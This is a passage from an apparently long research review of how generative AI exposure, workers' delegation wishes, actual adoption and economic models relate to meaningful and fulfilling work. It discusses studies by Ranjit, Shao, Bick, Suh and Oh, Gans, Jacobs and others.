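| requires awareness of other people's emotions | −0.21 | −0.29 to −0.12 |
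| helps to build relationships | −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 | −0.17 to −0.04 |

Exposed tasks that score high on creativity or freedom include working on basic layouts as an art director and constructing probability tables for fires and natural disasters as an actuary. Less exposed tasks that score high on relationships include counselling students and presenting purchase offers to home sellers.

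The creative and social sides of meaning thus have opposite relations to exposure. The seven differences average −0.02, so an index that weighted them equally would show almost no gap between exposed and less exposed tasks. The seven exclude the statement that the task "feels meaningful and worthwhile" and all five statements about pointlessness. The results support the claim that AI could do much of the creative and enjoyable part of computer work, but not the broader claim that it could do the most meaningful part.

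Of the two invented jobs, only the clerk's fits this pattern, since training new staff is social and less exposed. Going by these results, the designer's concept work is probably more exposed than resizing files.

### How reliable is the creativity result?

The difference in creativity is the largest of the seven and the least certain. When Ranjit and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the human ratings of the 171 tasks, the other six differences stayed about the same, but this one did not. They suggest that people underestimated how novel their tasks were, while GPT-4o made finer distinctions. This explanation is hard to accept because the researchers had chosen these people for their knowledge of the tasks.

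Sample size may be a better explanation. The researchers also favoured tasks with high exposure scores when choosing which to ask about, which probably left fewer tasks with lower scores for comparison.

The large dataset may also exaggerate the link, because GPT-4o's ratings and the exposure scores both depend on how the task is worded. An agricultural engineer's task of designing measuring and recording devices sounds inventive and reads like a patent. Tasks worded like this would tend to score high on both measures whether or not the people who do them feel creative. This doesn't explain the results for happiness and freedom, which were also higher for exposed tasks in the human ratings.

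It is also doubtful how well GPT-4o can stand in for workers. Ranjit and colleagues measured agreement among raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. It was 0.63 for the workers alone and 0.74 when GPT-4o's ratings were added. But adding GPT-4o's ratings still raised the figure by 0.08 after the researchers had shuffled them among the tasks. Nearly three quarters of the improvement came from adding a rater with a steady spread of answers, and only about a quarter from GPT-4o's judgements of particular tasks.

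GPT-4o also gave more favourable ratings than the workers did, and its ratings varied less from sector to sector. One of the largest disagreements was about lawyers drafting documents such as wills and contracts. On a scale of pointlessness from 0 to 4, GPT-4o's average rating was 0, while the human average was 1.93, close to neutral.

Even taken at face value, the differences are small. A gap of 0.29 points is equivalent to moving about three in ten exposed tasks up by one point on the creativity scale. If one exposed task and one less exposed task are picked at random, the exposed one has roughly a 56% chance of being more creative. Ranjit and colleagues defend their threshold of 0.1 points by arguing that the figures average over all sectors and that the differences within particular sectors are often much larger. With thousands of tasks, though, a difference can be statistically clear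 even if it is too small to tell us much about any one job.

The restriction to computer-based work leaves out most building, cleaning and hands-on care, so the results can't show whether the economy's most valued tasks are exposed. The filter may also have let through some tasks that aren't done on a computer. Ranjit and colleagues had exempted 427 occupations from it at an earlier stage, after GPT-4o wrongly excluded nurses and teachers, and their examples of less exposed tasks include oral surgery and bailiffs giving directions to the public. If many such tasks remained in the comparison, some of the difference in meeting in person reflects work that requires physical presence.

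### Patents as a guide to generative AI

The AI Impact Index's advantage over most exposure scores is that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what AI can do. Its weakness is that companies patent some kinds of AI much more than others. The occupations that Septiandri and colleagues rank as most affected include sound engineering technicians, air traffic controllers, and cardiovascular technologists, who have 16 of their 25 tasks matched to patents. Machinists and drivers of industrial trucks and tractors are also in the top 20. These rankings reflect heavy patenting in medical imaging and machine control.

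Proofreaders, by contrast, are among the 20 least affected occupations, along with paving workers and butchers. This ranking conflicts with most people's experience of using chatbots to correct documents. Dominski and colleagues found that proofreading is among the occupations whose exposure has risen most since 2022. The index covers patents only up to that year, when ChatGPT came out, so it mostly reflects earlier kinds of AI.

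Some matches between tasks and patents also look accidental. For operators of computer-controlled machine tools, the closest match pairs the task of entering new specifications with a patent for recording network changes in a blockchain ledger. Septiandri and colleagues acknowledge that companies patent some systems they never build and keep others secret, and that patenting rates differ between industries.

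The results may still hold for generative AI, which can clearly draft layouts and build probability tables, but these problems make the size of the differences, and perhaps the direction of some, uncertain. An easy test would be to combine the public human ratings with exposure scores for current language models and agents.

### Tasks that feel pointless

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) covers the same 202 workers and 171 tasks, but without simulated ratings. It combines the five statements about pointlessness into a single score. Workers who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the score is fairly consistent (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency, is 0.88).

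Tasks that seemed least pointless often involved decisions, visible results or work with other people, such as planning fundraising events or discussing lesson plans with colleagues. Processing loan applications and drafting legal documents seemed among the most pointless. People can also feel very differently about two tasks in the same job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs and medical information less meaningful.

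Workers also rated how much they would want AI to do each task for them if it could do it completely, and how much human involvement the task would need if AI helped. For each one-standard-deviation increase in a task's pointlessness, workers' wish to delegate it was 0.39 points stronger on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.48), and the human involvement they thought necessary was 0.22 points lower. For the most pointless third of tasks, workers preferred AI to be fast and simple and cared less about explanations.

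Ghia and colleagues describe their regression as including a separate fixed effect for each task, which would mean that it compares different people's ratings of the same task. If so, the 0.39 means that, of two lawyers who draft the same kind of contract, the one who finds it more pointless tends to be keener to hand it over to AI. The regression may therefore not quite support their conclusion that pointless tasks are the natural ones to give to AI. Tasks that most lawyers find pointless are probably also the ones that most would hand over, but comparing ratings of the same task doesn't show this.

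Each worker also gave all three answers about a task in the same survey. Someone fed up with loan applications might call them pointless, want to be rid of them, and underestimate how much checking an AI would need, all for the same reason. Ghia and colleagues note that they measured whether workers think AI could do the task with little help, not whether it can. They also warn that a task that feels pointless can still matter to the organization, for instance by keeping it within the law.

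### What workers want agents to do

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a larger survey, measured separately which tasks workers want AI to do and which it can do. Between January and May 2025, it asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. For each task, workers first rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about their job if AI could do it. They then answered the delegation question that Ghia and colleagues later borrowed, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

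The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks. When workers answered 3 or more, the survey asked why. In 69% of these cases they chose freeing up time for more valuable work, and in 47% they said the task was repetitive or tedious.

Workers were less willing to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and tasks whose automation would make them fear for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, so other factors matter too. Reluctance was greatest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average willingness rating above 3. One art director was happy for AI to take over the tedious parts of the workflow, but not to create content.

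The tasks at the extremes partly follow the line between drudgery and craft:

| Occupation | Task | Average wish for AI to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks | Correcting earlier pay errors | 4.60 |
| Statisticians | Reporting results in graphs and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts | Using analytic methods to understand or predict operations | 4.33 |
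| Graphic designers | Creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |
| Editors | Writing stories, articles or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Asking vendors what materials are available | 1.50 |
| Travel clerks | Tracing lost baggage | 1.50 |

Designers and editors want to keep the creative core of their work. But logistics analysts would hand the analysis to AI, though it sounds like the skilled part of the job, and keep the phone calls to vendors. Tracing lost suitcases ranks last among the tasks workers want AI to take over, even though hardly anyone would describe it as a calling. The clerks who do it may like helping worried passengers, or they may not trust AI to find the bag.

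The average for any single task is weak evidence. Many of the averages end in .33 or .67, which suggests that only three, six or nine people rated those tasks. Shao and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5% of the remaining variation in wishes was between tasks, and the rest was among people rating the same task. Designers may on average want to keep concept work, but some would like to give it up, so a list of "tasks workers want to automate" will be wrong for many of those workers.

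### Wishes compared with capability and investment

Shao and colleagues had 52 AI researchers and practitioners judge how well the AI of early 2025 could do each task, with at least two experts per task. They then divided the tasks into four groups by workers' wishes and AI's capability. The table gives the share of all tasks in each group.

| | AI could do it | AI could not yet do it |
|---|---|---|
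| Workers want AI to do it | 43.1% | 12.7% |
| Workers would rather keep it | 31.6% | 12.6% |

Based on these shares, AI could do about 77% of the tasks that workers want to hand over and about 72% of those they would rather keep. The correlation between workers' wishes and AI's capability is 0.17. Averages over a handful of raters are noisy, which pulls the correlation towards zero, so the true figure is probably higher, perhaps around 0.3. Even then, whether AI can do a task only weakly predicts whether workers want it to.

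The capability ratings are well out of date. For example, the experts rated mathematicians as one of the two occupations where people were most indispensable, but AI's results in mathematics since then have made that rating obsolete. Many of the tasks in the right-hand column presumably now belong in the left. Unless workers' wishes have changed too, AI can now do more of the tasks they want to hand over and more of those they want to keep.

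Because delegation comes in degrees, Shao and colleagues also developed a five-level Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI agent handles the task alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. At H3 the agent and the human work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

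Workers most often chose H3, which was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. H5 was the most common answer only among editors. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower one for the rest. The experts most often chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, travel agents and proofreaders. The patent index rated proofreaders differently.

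Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level of involvement they desire. But they asked workers how much collaboration would be needed to complete the task effectively, so some may have answered with what they thought was necessary and others with what they preferred. The gap between workers and experts could exist because workers want to stay involved, because workers underrate AI, or because experts underrate the job.

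To see where investment goes, Shao and colleagues identified 1,723 AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and had a language model match them to the tasks their products serve. Tasks that workers would rather keep account for 41.0% of these matches, slightly less than the 44.2% expected if companies had chosen tasks at random. Shao and colleagues call the 41.0% a critical mismatch, but they also found no significant difference between the four groups in the average number of companies per task. Investors seem to pay little attention to workers' wishes. Their concentration on software and business analysis stands out more.

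### How all three findings can be true

AI may be best placed to do creative and enjoyable tasks, while workers see pointless tasks as the most suitable for AI. Both can be true because Ranjit and colleagues studied which tasks AI could do, and Ghia and colleagues studied which tasks workers would give it. The survey by Shao and colleagues measured both and found little connection between them. For example, a designer whose software can produce concepts and resize files may want it only to resize files, but both tasks are still exposed to AI.

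Tasks exposed to AI can include plenty of drudgery and still be more creative on average. In Ranjit and colleagues' large dataset, exposed tasks were about as pointless as other tasks. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4o rated legal drafting as not at all pointless, while workers rated it near the middle of the scale. But it fits with Shao and colleagues' finding that AI can do most of what workers want to hand over.

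A task can also require little creativity without being pointless. Discussing lesson plans with a colleague may take little originality, but teachers rarely find it pointless. Correcting an underpaid employee's wages takes even less and matters a great deal to the employee, yet payroll clerks would like AI to do it. People evidently want to hand over some useful tasks as well as the pointless ones, perhaps because they value the result and not the process.

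Workers' preferences protect the tasks they value only if workers have a say in how their employer uses AI. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to expose to AI, often under pressure to improve efficiency. A design agency might use AI for concept work because that saves more money than using it to resize files, even if all its designers would rather have AI do the resizing.

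## What workers use AI for in practice

Exposure scores and workers' wishes don't measure what people actually do at work, which also depends on habit, office rules and the boss. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of Americans which of their tasks they use generative AI for. They used the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64 weighted to match official labour statistics. About 5,000 people answered in each of four waves between August 2025 and May 2026.

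Workers named their occupation, then saw the ten activities that matter most in it, according to O*NET. They ticked the ones they perform, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work also ticked the ones it regularly helps with. An activity's adoption rate is the share of workers performing it who use AI for it.

Rates of AI use are highest for analysis, planning and writing. About 61% of people who read documents for technical information use AI to do it, and the same share use it to prepare research reports. The rate is 58% for analysing data to find trends and 55% for developing marketing plans. It falls to 15% for preparing health or medical documents, 8% for checking documents for accuracy or compliance, and 4% for operating office equipment. The rate is zero for driving vehicles and collecting specimens from patients, although some of the zeros may come from as few as 20 answers.

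This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI takes over tedious work first. Most medical paperwork is still done without AI, though many doctors would gladly be rid of it. Bick and colleagues didn't ask which tasks people value, but research and planning are probably more satisfying than compliance checks for most people who do both.

Someone who uses AI for a research report may have it draft the argument or only tidy the references. O*NET mostly names tasks by their purpose, so an interesting task can include dull steps that aren't listed separately. High adoption for research reports therefore doesn't show that AI has taken over the part researchers enjoy.

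### Where use departs from exposure

Exposure scores predict the ranking of occupations by adoption moderately well. Felten and colleagues' index accounts for 53% of the variation. Eloundou and colleagues' scores account for 5% if tasks that need added software get no weight, 40% if they get half weight and 50% if they get full weight. Across tasks, the same three versions account for 7%, 34% and 44%. Mouchel and colleagues argued that no data can settle how much weight these tasks deserve, but the adoption data at least suggest that leaving them out gives a poor ranking.

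The table compares actual adoption with the rate Bick and colleagues predicted from the full-weight scores. The largest prediction errors matter for the question about meaningful work.

| Occupation | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Data entry keyers | 56% | 27% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
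| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | 21% | 49% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Computer and information research scientists | 55% | 87% |

Clerical workers use AI much less than their exposure suggests. Bick and colleagues suspect many lack the technical skills or face rules about confidential data. They also think the occupations with unexpectedly high adoption tend to give workers a lot of autonomy, which lets them try new tools without asking anyone. If so, AI use is skewed towards autonomous jobs even more than exposure is.

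The autonomy explanation is plausible for chief executives but less so for the laundry workers and shuttle drivers on the list. Bick and colleagues didn't measure autonomy, and some of the odder entries could be due to chance in small samples. O*NET's ratings of discretion, which Yu compared with exposure, would allow a proper test of the explanation.

Low use among clerks also doesn't prove that AI hasn't affected clerical work. An employer can buy software that processes insurance claims, and its clerks may never use it or know that it contains generative AI. If the employer then needs fewer clerks, a survey of employed people will miss the ones who left. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because people may overlook AI built into other products.

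### Broad but shallow use

More than 80% of occupations have adoption rates above 20%, but only about 15% have rates above 70%. No task has an adoption rate above 70%, and fewer than 3% of tasks have rates above 50%. People with the same job who do the same task often differ in whether they use AI for it.

Bick and colleagues found that the task itself explains about 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding age, sex, race and education raises this to 13%, whereas accounting for each person's general tendency to use AI raises it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work and others for almost none of it, so a statement such as "AI has taken over market analysis" is true of only some analysts.

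Use also seems to spread from one task to another. Among current users in the same occupation, those who were already using AI six months earlier use it for about 0.4 more tasks than those who weren't. This could be because enthusiasts started sooner. To reduce that problem, Bick and colleagues took each task and predicted a person's AI use on their other tasks from how often different workers use it for those tasks. A 10-percentage-point increase in use on the other tasks went with a 5-to-7-point increase on the given task. A designer who starts by using AI to resize files may therefore end up using it for concepts too, although the estimate assumes that, within the same broad occupational group, keener users don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to AI.

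Workers still spend a small part of their time using AI. According to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, Americans spent 5.3% of their work hours using generative AI in August 2026 and saved time equal to 2.1% of work hours. About 40.5% of workers used it, so a typical user with a 40-hour week would spend roughly five hours on it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share of hours at 4.1% in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. The August figure is lower than the second-quarter one, but a single quarter's drop doesn't establish a trend.

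### Time saved and fulfilling work in Korea

Suh and Oh (2026), two Bank of Korea economists, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. Workers reported how AI had changed the hours each of their main tasks takes and how much they now produce, with their output before AI set at 100. To capture whether people cared about the tasks, which hours and adoption rates don't measure, the survey also had them rate whether each one gives them "personal fulfillment or a sense of achievement".

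About 52% of workers had used generative AI for their job, and 37% had used it in the previous week. Recent users saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Roughly half of them saved little or nothing, and a small group saved more than 20%. The average saving across all workers, including non-users, was 1.4%.

Workers who saved more time with AI did not increase their output more. The correlation between time saved and the change in output is 0.008, and it stays near zero after adjusting for occupation and industry. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly use the saved time for leisure on the job.

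The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. It means that the workers who saved the most time didn't raise their output more than others, but average output could still have risen. Workers' estimates of their own output before AI also probably contain a lot of error, which hides real relationships. The share of work time spent on leisure rose by only 1.3 percentage points, probably less than half the time saved. The rest may have gone into other tasks or shorter days.

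The share of time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Suh and Oh note that relatively few workers are clearly better off considering both their time and their mix of tasks. They don't conclude that AI generally gives people more time for work they value, or less.

The largest time savings were in problem-solving and data analysis (11.8%) and in developing educational materials (9.8%), which sound more like a job's main skilled work than its chores. Handling complaints was among the few tasks that tended to take longer. Among professionals in culture, arts and sports, a single task accounted for an average of 84% of each user's time savings, compared with about 70% for all users. AI seems to have sped up only one part of these jobs. But this group has only 43 people, and Suh and Oh don't identify the task, which could be anything from illustration to grant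 applications.

### A model of fulfilment

Suh and Oh use a simple model to interpret their results. A worker's welfare depends on consumption, leisure and the fulfilment that comes from work:

welfare = u(C, leisure, M), where M = Σ ωᵢ × ℓᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the time spent on task i and ωᵢ is how fulfilling an hour of it is. Consumption equals wages. AI raises the worker's efficiency at a task by a proportion α but also brings a cost κ, such as writing prompts and checking results:

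efficiency with AI = (1 + α) × old efficiency − κ

Suppose someone writes two letters an hour, and AI raises this to three before counting time spent prompting and checking. If that time reduces output by 0.4 letters an hour, the worker writes 2.6 and AI helps. If it reduces output by 1.2, the worker writes 1.8 and would be better off without AI.

The effect on welfare then depends on which task AI speeds up and what the worker does with the time saved. In the following invented example, a worker has 12 hours of fulfilling work (ω = 1) and 24 hours of drudgery (ω = 0), and AI saves six hours.

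| What happens | Fulfilling hours (M) | Hours of drudgery | Extra leisure | Fulfilling share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 | 24 | 0 | 33% |
| AI shortens drudgery, worker rests | 12 | 18 | 6 | 40% |
| AI shortens drudgery, worker does more fulfilling work | 18 | 18 | 0 | 50% |
| AI shortens fulfilling work, worker rests | 6 | 24 | 6 | 20% |
| AI shortens fulfilling work, worker gets more drudgery | 6 | 30 | 0 | 17% |

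The last case is the worrying one, because the worker loses fulfilment without gaining any rest. The fourth is ambiguous, since a tired enough worker might prefer it to the starting point. Suh and Oh call M, their measure of fulfilment, an average, but their formula adds up hours. M therefore stays at 12 in the second case, even though the fulfilling share of work rises from 33% to 40%.

The model also assumes that fulfilment comes from time spent. Under this formula, an illustrator who finishes the same pictures in half the time loses half the fulfilment. That seems right only if the pleasure is in drawing rather than in the finished pictures. The model also keeps ω fixed when workers use AI for the task, although an hour of correcting generated pictures may be much less fulfilling than an hour of drawing.

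Suh and Oh examined job satisfaction, though they did not estimate the model. Workers rated how AI had changed their satisfaction on a scale from −5 to +5. Each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with a rating 0.039 points higher, even after adjusting for changes in output. That amounts to about 0.15 points for the average user, who saved 3.8% of their time, and about 0.8 points for someone who saved 20%.

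This supports the view that people like having more time. But the regression leaves out changes in the share of fulfilling tasks, so it can't show whether workers would accept less fulfilling work in exchange for an easier day. People who like AI may also overstate the time it saves and how satisfied it makes them.

### What chat records add

AI companies can see what people type, so they don't have to rely on users' memories. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft classified the work activities in 200,000 conversations with Bing Copilot. OpenAI and Anthropic have done similar studies of ChatGPT and Claude. Bick and colleagues compared all three studies with their own survey by calculating the share of AI use in each of 332 groups of tasks.

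| Source | Largest group of tasks | Share of use in that source | Share in the US survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Editing written materials | 15.1% | 0.1% |
| Anthropic | Designing computer systems or applications | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Microsoft | Gathering information from various sources | 23.2% | 0.5% |

The largest group in the survey is directing an organization's operations, at 4.1%. The survey's shares correlate only weakly with the companies' shares (0.10 to 0.34), and the companies' shares correlate hardly more strongly with one another (0.08 to 0.38).

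Much of the disagreement probably comes from classification. An economics professor who asks a chatbot to analyse data is, in O*NET's terms, researching a topic in their area of expertise. Software that classifies the chat alone will tend to label it data analysis, which O*NET doesn't list as a task for economics professors, so any index built on that label will assign the use to another occupation. The chat records are better for identifying the activity, such as editing or searching, and the survey is better for identifying its purpose. Together they are consistent with people using AI for fairly ordinary steps within skilled work, though they don't prove it.

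The same problem affects "observed exposure", Anthropic's measure of the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. In Anthropic (2026), users' own estimates of how much of their work AI could do alone were higher than observed exposure but lower than a standard exposure score. The respondents use Claude regularly, so their estimates may not be typical of their occupations.

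In Anthropic's data on its chat and office products, more than 80% of conversations that produce creative writing are personal, with a lot of fan fiction and poetry. Only 13% are for work, mostly video scripts, screenplays and speeches. However, about 80% of conversations that produce marketing copy and articles are for work. AI is clearly doing some of what paid writers do, but counting all creative conversations as writers' work would greatly exaggerate how much.

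*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) provides an independent check on the company figures, using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It gives the most weight to arts occupations, whereas Anthropic's earlier index gives the most to computing. If WildChat's users are like Claude's, much of that "arts" use is a hobby. The index also finds that AI is used for at least three quarters of tasks in only 0.4% of occupations, compared with Anthropic's estimate of 4%.

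In clerical work, AI use can fall far below what AI is capable of. Anthropic's January 2026 report describes Claude as proficient in large parts of a data entry keyer's job, but in the US survey only 27% of data entry keyers use any generative AI. Documents and reports make up 20% of Claude's work conversations, emails 7%, and analyses and summaries 6%. A report can be routine or original, so these categories don't separate clerical from analytical work very well.

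The companies are reporting on their own products, using samples and categories they chose, and they have a commercial interest in showing that people use AI for valuable work. Their records cover only their own users, and the OpenAI and Anthropic data in Bick and colleagues' comparison exclude accounts provided by employers.

### Whether the remaining work is less skilled

Anthropic's January report also finds that the tasks people bring to Claude require more education than the average task in the economy. If those tasks became a smaller part of people's jobs, the remaining work would be less skilled on average. Travel agents, for example, would lose complicated trip planning and keep routine ticket purchasing. In some other white-collar occupations, Claude handles the least skilled tasks, so the remaining work would be more skilled.

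An earlier draft of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* similarly reports that workers in some occupations use AI mainly for high-expertise work, while those in others use it mainly for low-expertise work. General claims that AI deskills jobs, or that it frees people for more skilled work, are therefore likely to be wrong for many occupations.

The travel agent example assumes that a task takes up less of a job once people use AI for it. Travel agents might instead plan more trips, or better ones, and keep making the decisions. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about the tasks of well-paid occupations have about 1.5 times as many user messages as conversations about the tasks of low-paid ones. People seem to stay involved in the more valuable work, at least when they use a chatbot. Education is also only a rough guide to fulfilment. A travel agent who does less planning might miss it,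 or be glad to spend more time with customers.

### Agents and delegation

Agents make it easier to hand over a whole task. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) still found a slight increase in augmentation. But in its June report, the median ordinary Claude conversation that produces a blog post or article has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produces one in Claude Code, a programming agent that people also use for other work, has a single human prompt. For a professional writer, that is roughly the difference between writing with an assistant and commissioning a piece from someone else.

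Anthropic also rated how much each conversation left to Claude's judgement, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code conversations scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. A gap remained when both products ran the same model, so how much of a task people keep depends on the tool's design as well as on what the AI can do.

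Claude users who delegate more are more likely to expect AI to make their work more meaningful over the next year. The survey covers about 9,700 regular users, 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, and measures expectations rather than outcomes. People who already enjoy working with AI may delegate the most.

The worker surveys are less informative about agents. Suh and Oh's fieldwork ended in June 2025. Bick and colleagues tell respondents that generative AI produces content in response to prompts, and give ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, so some people may not think of agents when they answer. If an agent works on a report for an hour while its user is at lunch, that hour presumably is not counted in the 5.3% of work hours that people spend using AI.

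## Economic models of meaning, and the price workers put on it

Textbook economics treats work as a sacrifice of free time for pay, and assumes people would work less if they could keep the money. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), Susskind points out that economists have mostly studied technology's effects on employment and earnings. Susskind also argues that the link between work and meaning is less clear, and varies more from worker to worker, than people usually suppose.

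Economic models can include meaning by treating it as a non-monetary benefit, like a short commute or pleasant colleagues. Economists can then estimate how much pay a worker would give up for it.

### What a meaningful job is worth

Suppose an editor at a small publisher earns 40,000 a year and values the meaning of the work at a further 8,000. The editor could earn 46,000 at an insurance office, doing work that means nothing to them. They stay because the publishing job is worth 48,000 to them in total. They give up 6,000 a year in pay for meaning they value at 8,000, so the pay gap between the two jobs understates the value of the meaning they would lose by moving.

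Comparing pay and meaning across a whole workforce may not show this trade-off, because people with scarce skills can often get more of both. Many individuals may therefore be accepting lower pay for work they value, even though the correlation between pay and meaning in the British survey is near zero.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, uses a formula for the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to stop working:

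required income = salary + (non-monetary value of working − non-monetary value of not working) / α

Here α is how much the person values an extra unit of money, so dividing by it converts meaning into money. If the editor would find no comparable meaning outside work, the required income is 40,000 + 8,000 = 48,000, or 120% of salary. If AI takes over the job and the government replaces the whole wage, the editor is still 8,000 short. With a benefit of 60% of salary, they lose 16,000 of income as well as the 8,000 worth of meaning.

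This calculation leaves out the value of free time, which may be large. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a study of how the speed of AI adoption affects workers, uses an estimate by the economists Mas and Pallais that time out of work is worth about 58% of full-time earnings. They based it on randomized offers of different wages and hours. For the editor, 58% is 23,200, which would cut the required income to 24,800, or 62% of salary. This figure is rough because the estimate may already include some of what people like or dislike about their work.

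On these numbers, the editor would gladly quit in return for 70% of their salary, even though they would lose meaning worth 8,000 to them. Someone's willingness to stop working for less than full pay therefore doesn't show that the job means nothing to them. A person whose wage is replaced can also lose meaning without being worse off overall.

### How a machine could reduce meaning without being used

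In Suh and Oh's model, AI changes fulfilment by changing how long people spend on each task. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) considers a loss that can occur without any change in anyone's working day. Gans assumes that workers value both producing something useful and the difference their own performance makes. A machine that can do the task leaves the first unchanged but reduces the second, even if nobody uses the machine.

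The editor's case illustrates the steps, again with invented numbers. Suppose 3,000 of the 8,000 comes from helping to produce good books, and 5,000 from knowing that the books would be worse without them. A developer then demonstrates a system that edits equally well, and the 5,000 disappears. The job is now worth 43,000 to the editor, 3,000 less than the 46,000 they could have at the insurance office, so the publisher has to raise the salary by 3,000, to 43,000, to keep them.

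Suppose the system costs the developer 41,000 a year to provide. Before the demonstration, the publisher would have paid at most 40,000 for it, so the developer couldn't have made a profit. Now the developer can charge 42,000 and still be cheaper than the editor.

| Situation | Publisher pays | Editor's pay plus meaning | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 40,000 | 48,000 | 0 |
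| Afterwards, if the editor stays | 43,000 | 46,000 | 0 |
| Afterwards, if the publisher licenses the system | 42,000 | 46,000 (at the insurance office) | 1,000 |

In the last row, the editor and the publisher are each 2,000 worse off and the developer is 1,000 better off, a net loss of 3,000. The developer profits only because the demonstration made the human alternative more expensive. Gans calls this a "meaning externality" in the paper's original version, from July 2026. An externality is a cost that falls on people who did not cause it.

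The middle row shows how work can lose value before any job disappears. Although the publisher never buys the system, it pays 3,000 more for the same editing and the editor is 2,000 worse off, and no one else gains what they lose.

How the editor and the publisher share the loss depends on wages. Before the demonstration, the editor was 2,000 better off than they would have been at the insurance office, a margin economists call a rent. If the contract fixes the salary at 40,000, the editor can lose up to this 2,000 before it makes sense to leave. A new recruit with the same tastes and the same alternative would have taken the job for 38,000 before the demonstration and would want 43,000 after it, so the publisher would bear the whole 5,000. An editor with no other job to go to has a much larger rent and may have to bear the whole loss.

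Gans also concludes that accepting low pay for meaningful work may not protect people from automation. A lower wage normally makes a job less attractive to automate, but a developer choosing which tasks to automate sets its fee against what human work will cost after the invention. Compare the editor's job with a second job that pays 42,000 and carries no such meaning. Before any demonstration, a machine that did the second job could earn a higher fee. Afterwards, the editor's job costs 43,000 to fill and becomes the better target.

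Data on start-ups show little sign of this yet. Shao and colleagues found slightly fewer AI companies working on tasks that workers want to keep than there would be if companies chose tasks at random. This is only an indirect test, because a worker can enjoy a task without caring whether a machine could do it.

The publicity doesn't have to reflect technical progress. In Gans's original version, better quality improves what the machine produces, but more public attention alone only weakens human work. An impressive demonstration of a mediocre editing system could therefore do harm without making any books better.

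### The assumption that carries the result

Gans's result depends on people caring whether a machine *could* do their work, not only whether it does. If the editor's 5,000 came from the pleasure of improving sentences, or from authors' gratitude, a demonstration might not affect it. In that case, the publisher's costs would stay at 40,000 and the developer would make no sale.

There is some reason to doubt the assumption. Most employees already know that another person could replace them, and many still find their work meaningful. A machine may be different. A human replacement would have to give up other useful work, so the first worker's effort still adds something to the world, but this is no longer true if copies of the machine are cheap and plentiful. Still, people may not reason about their jobs this way, and those who do might get used to the machine after a few months.

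The effect would also be weaker where AI does the task badly, or where a person is still responsible for the result. An editor who catches the AI's errors contributes something the AI can't. And some work, such as a hospice visit, matters to its recipients because a person does it. Experiments on how much credit people feel they deserve for work done with AI test a similar mechanism.

If the assumption is right, though, low use of AI may not protect the meaning of people's work. Receptionists and medical secretaries use AI far less than their exposure scores predict, but on Gans's account their work could already have lost some of its meaning.

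### A survey of what workers would accept to quit

Jacobs, who works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, tried to measure the non-monetary value of work directly. The polling organization More in Common surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026, and Jacobs published the first version of the results in October. Google DeepMind, which supported the survey, develops AI and so has an interest in how people see its effects on work.

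Workers rated the importance of eight aspects of working life, and Jacobs assigned each worker to one of four profiles by what they rated highest. The survey then offered them a guaranteed income to quit their job, starting at 60% of their salary and rising in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. They would keep their benefits, such as healthcare and pensions.

| Profile | What matters most | Share of workers with a profile | Median income to quit, as % of salary | Refuse even 120% |
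|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Purpose, learning, contributing to society | 33% | 90% | 23% |
| Transactional | Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% |
| Community | Belonging and meeting people | 23% | 80% | 17% |
| Status-driven | Recognition from others | 17% | 70% | 17% |

A slight majority of all workers would leave for 80% of their salary, and about three quarters would leave for 100%. A fifth would refuse even 120%. The share who would refuse 120% is 29% in India, where the online sample consists mostly of graduates and office workers, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries.

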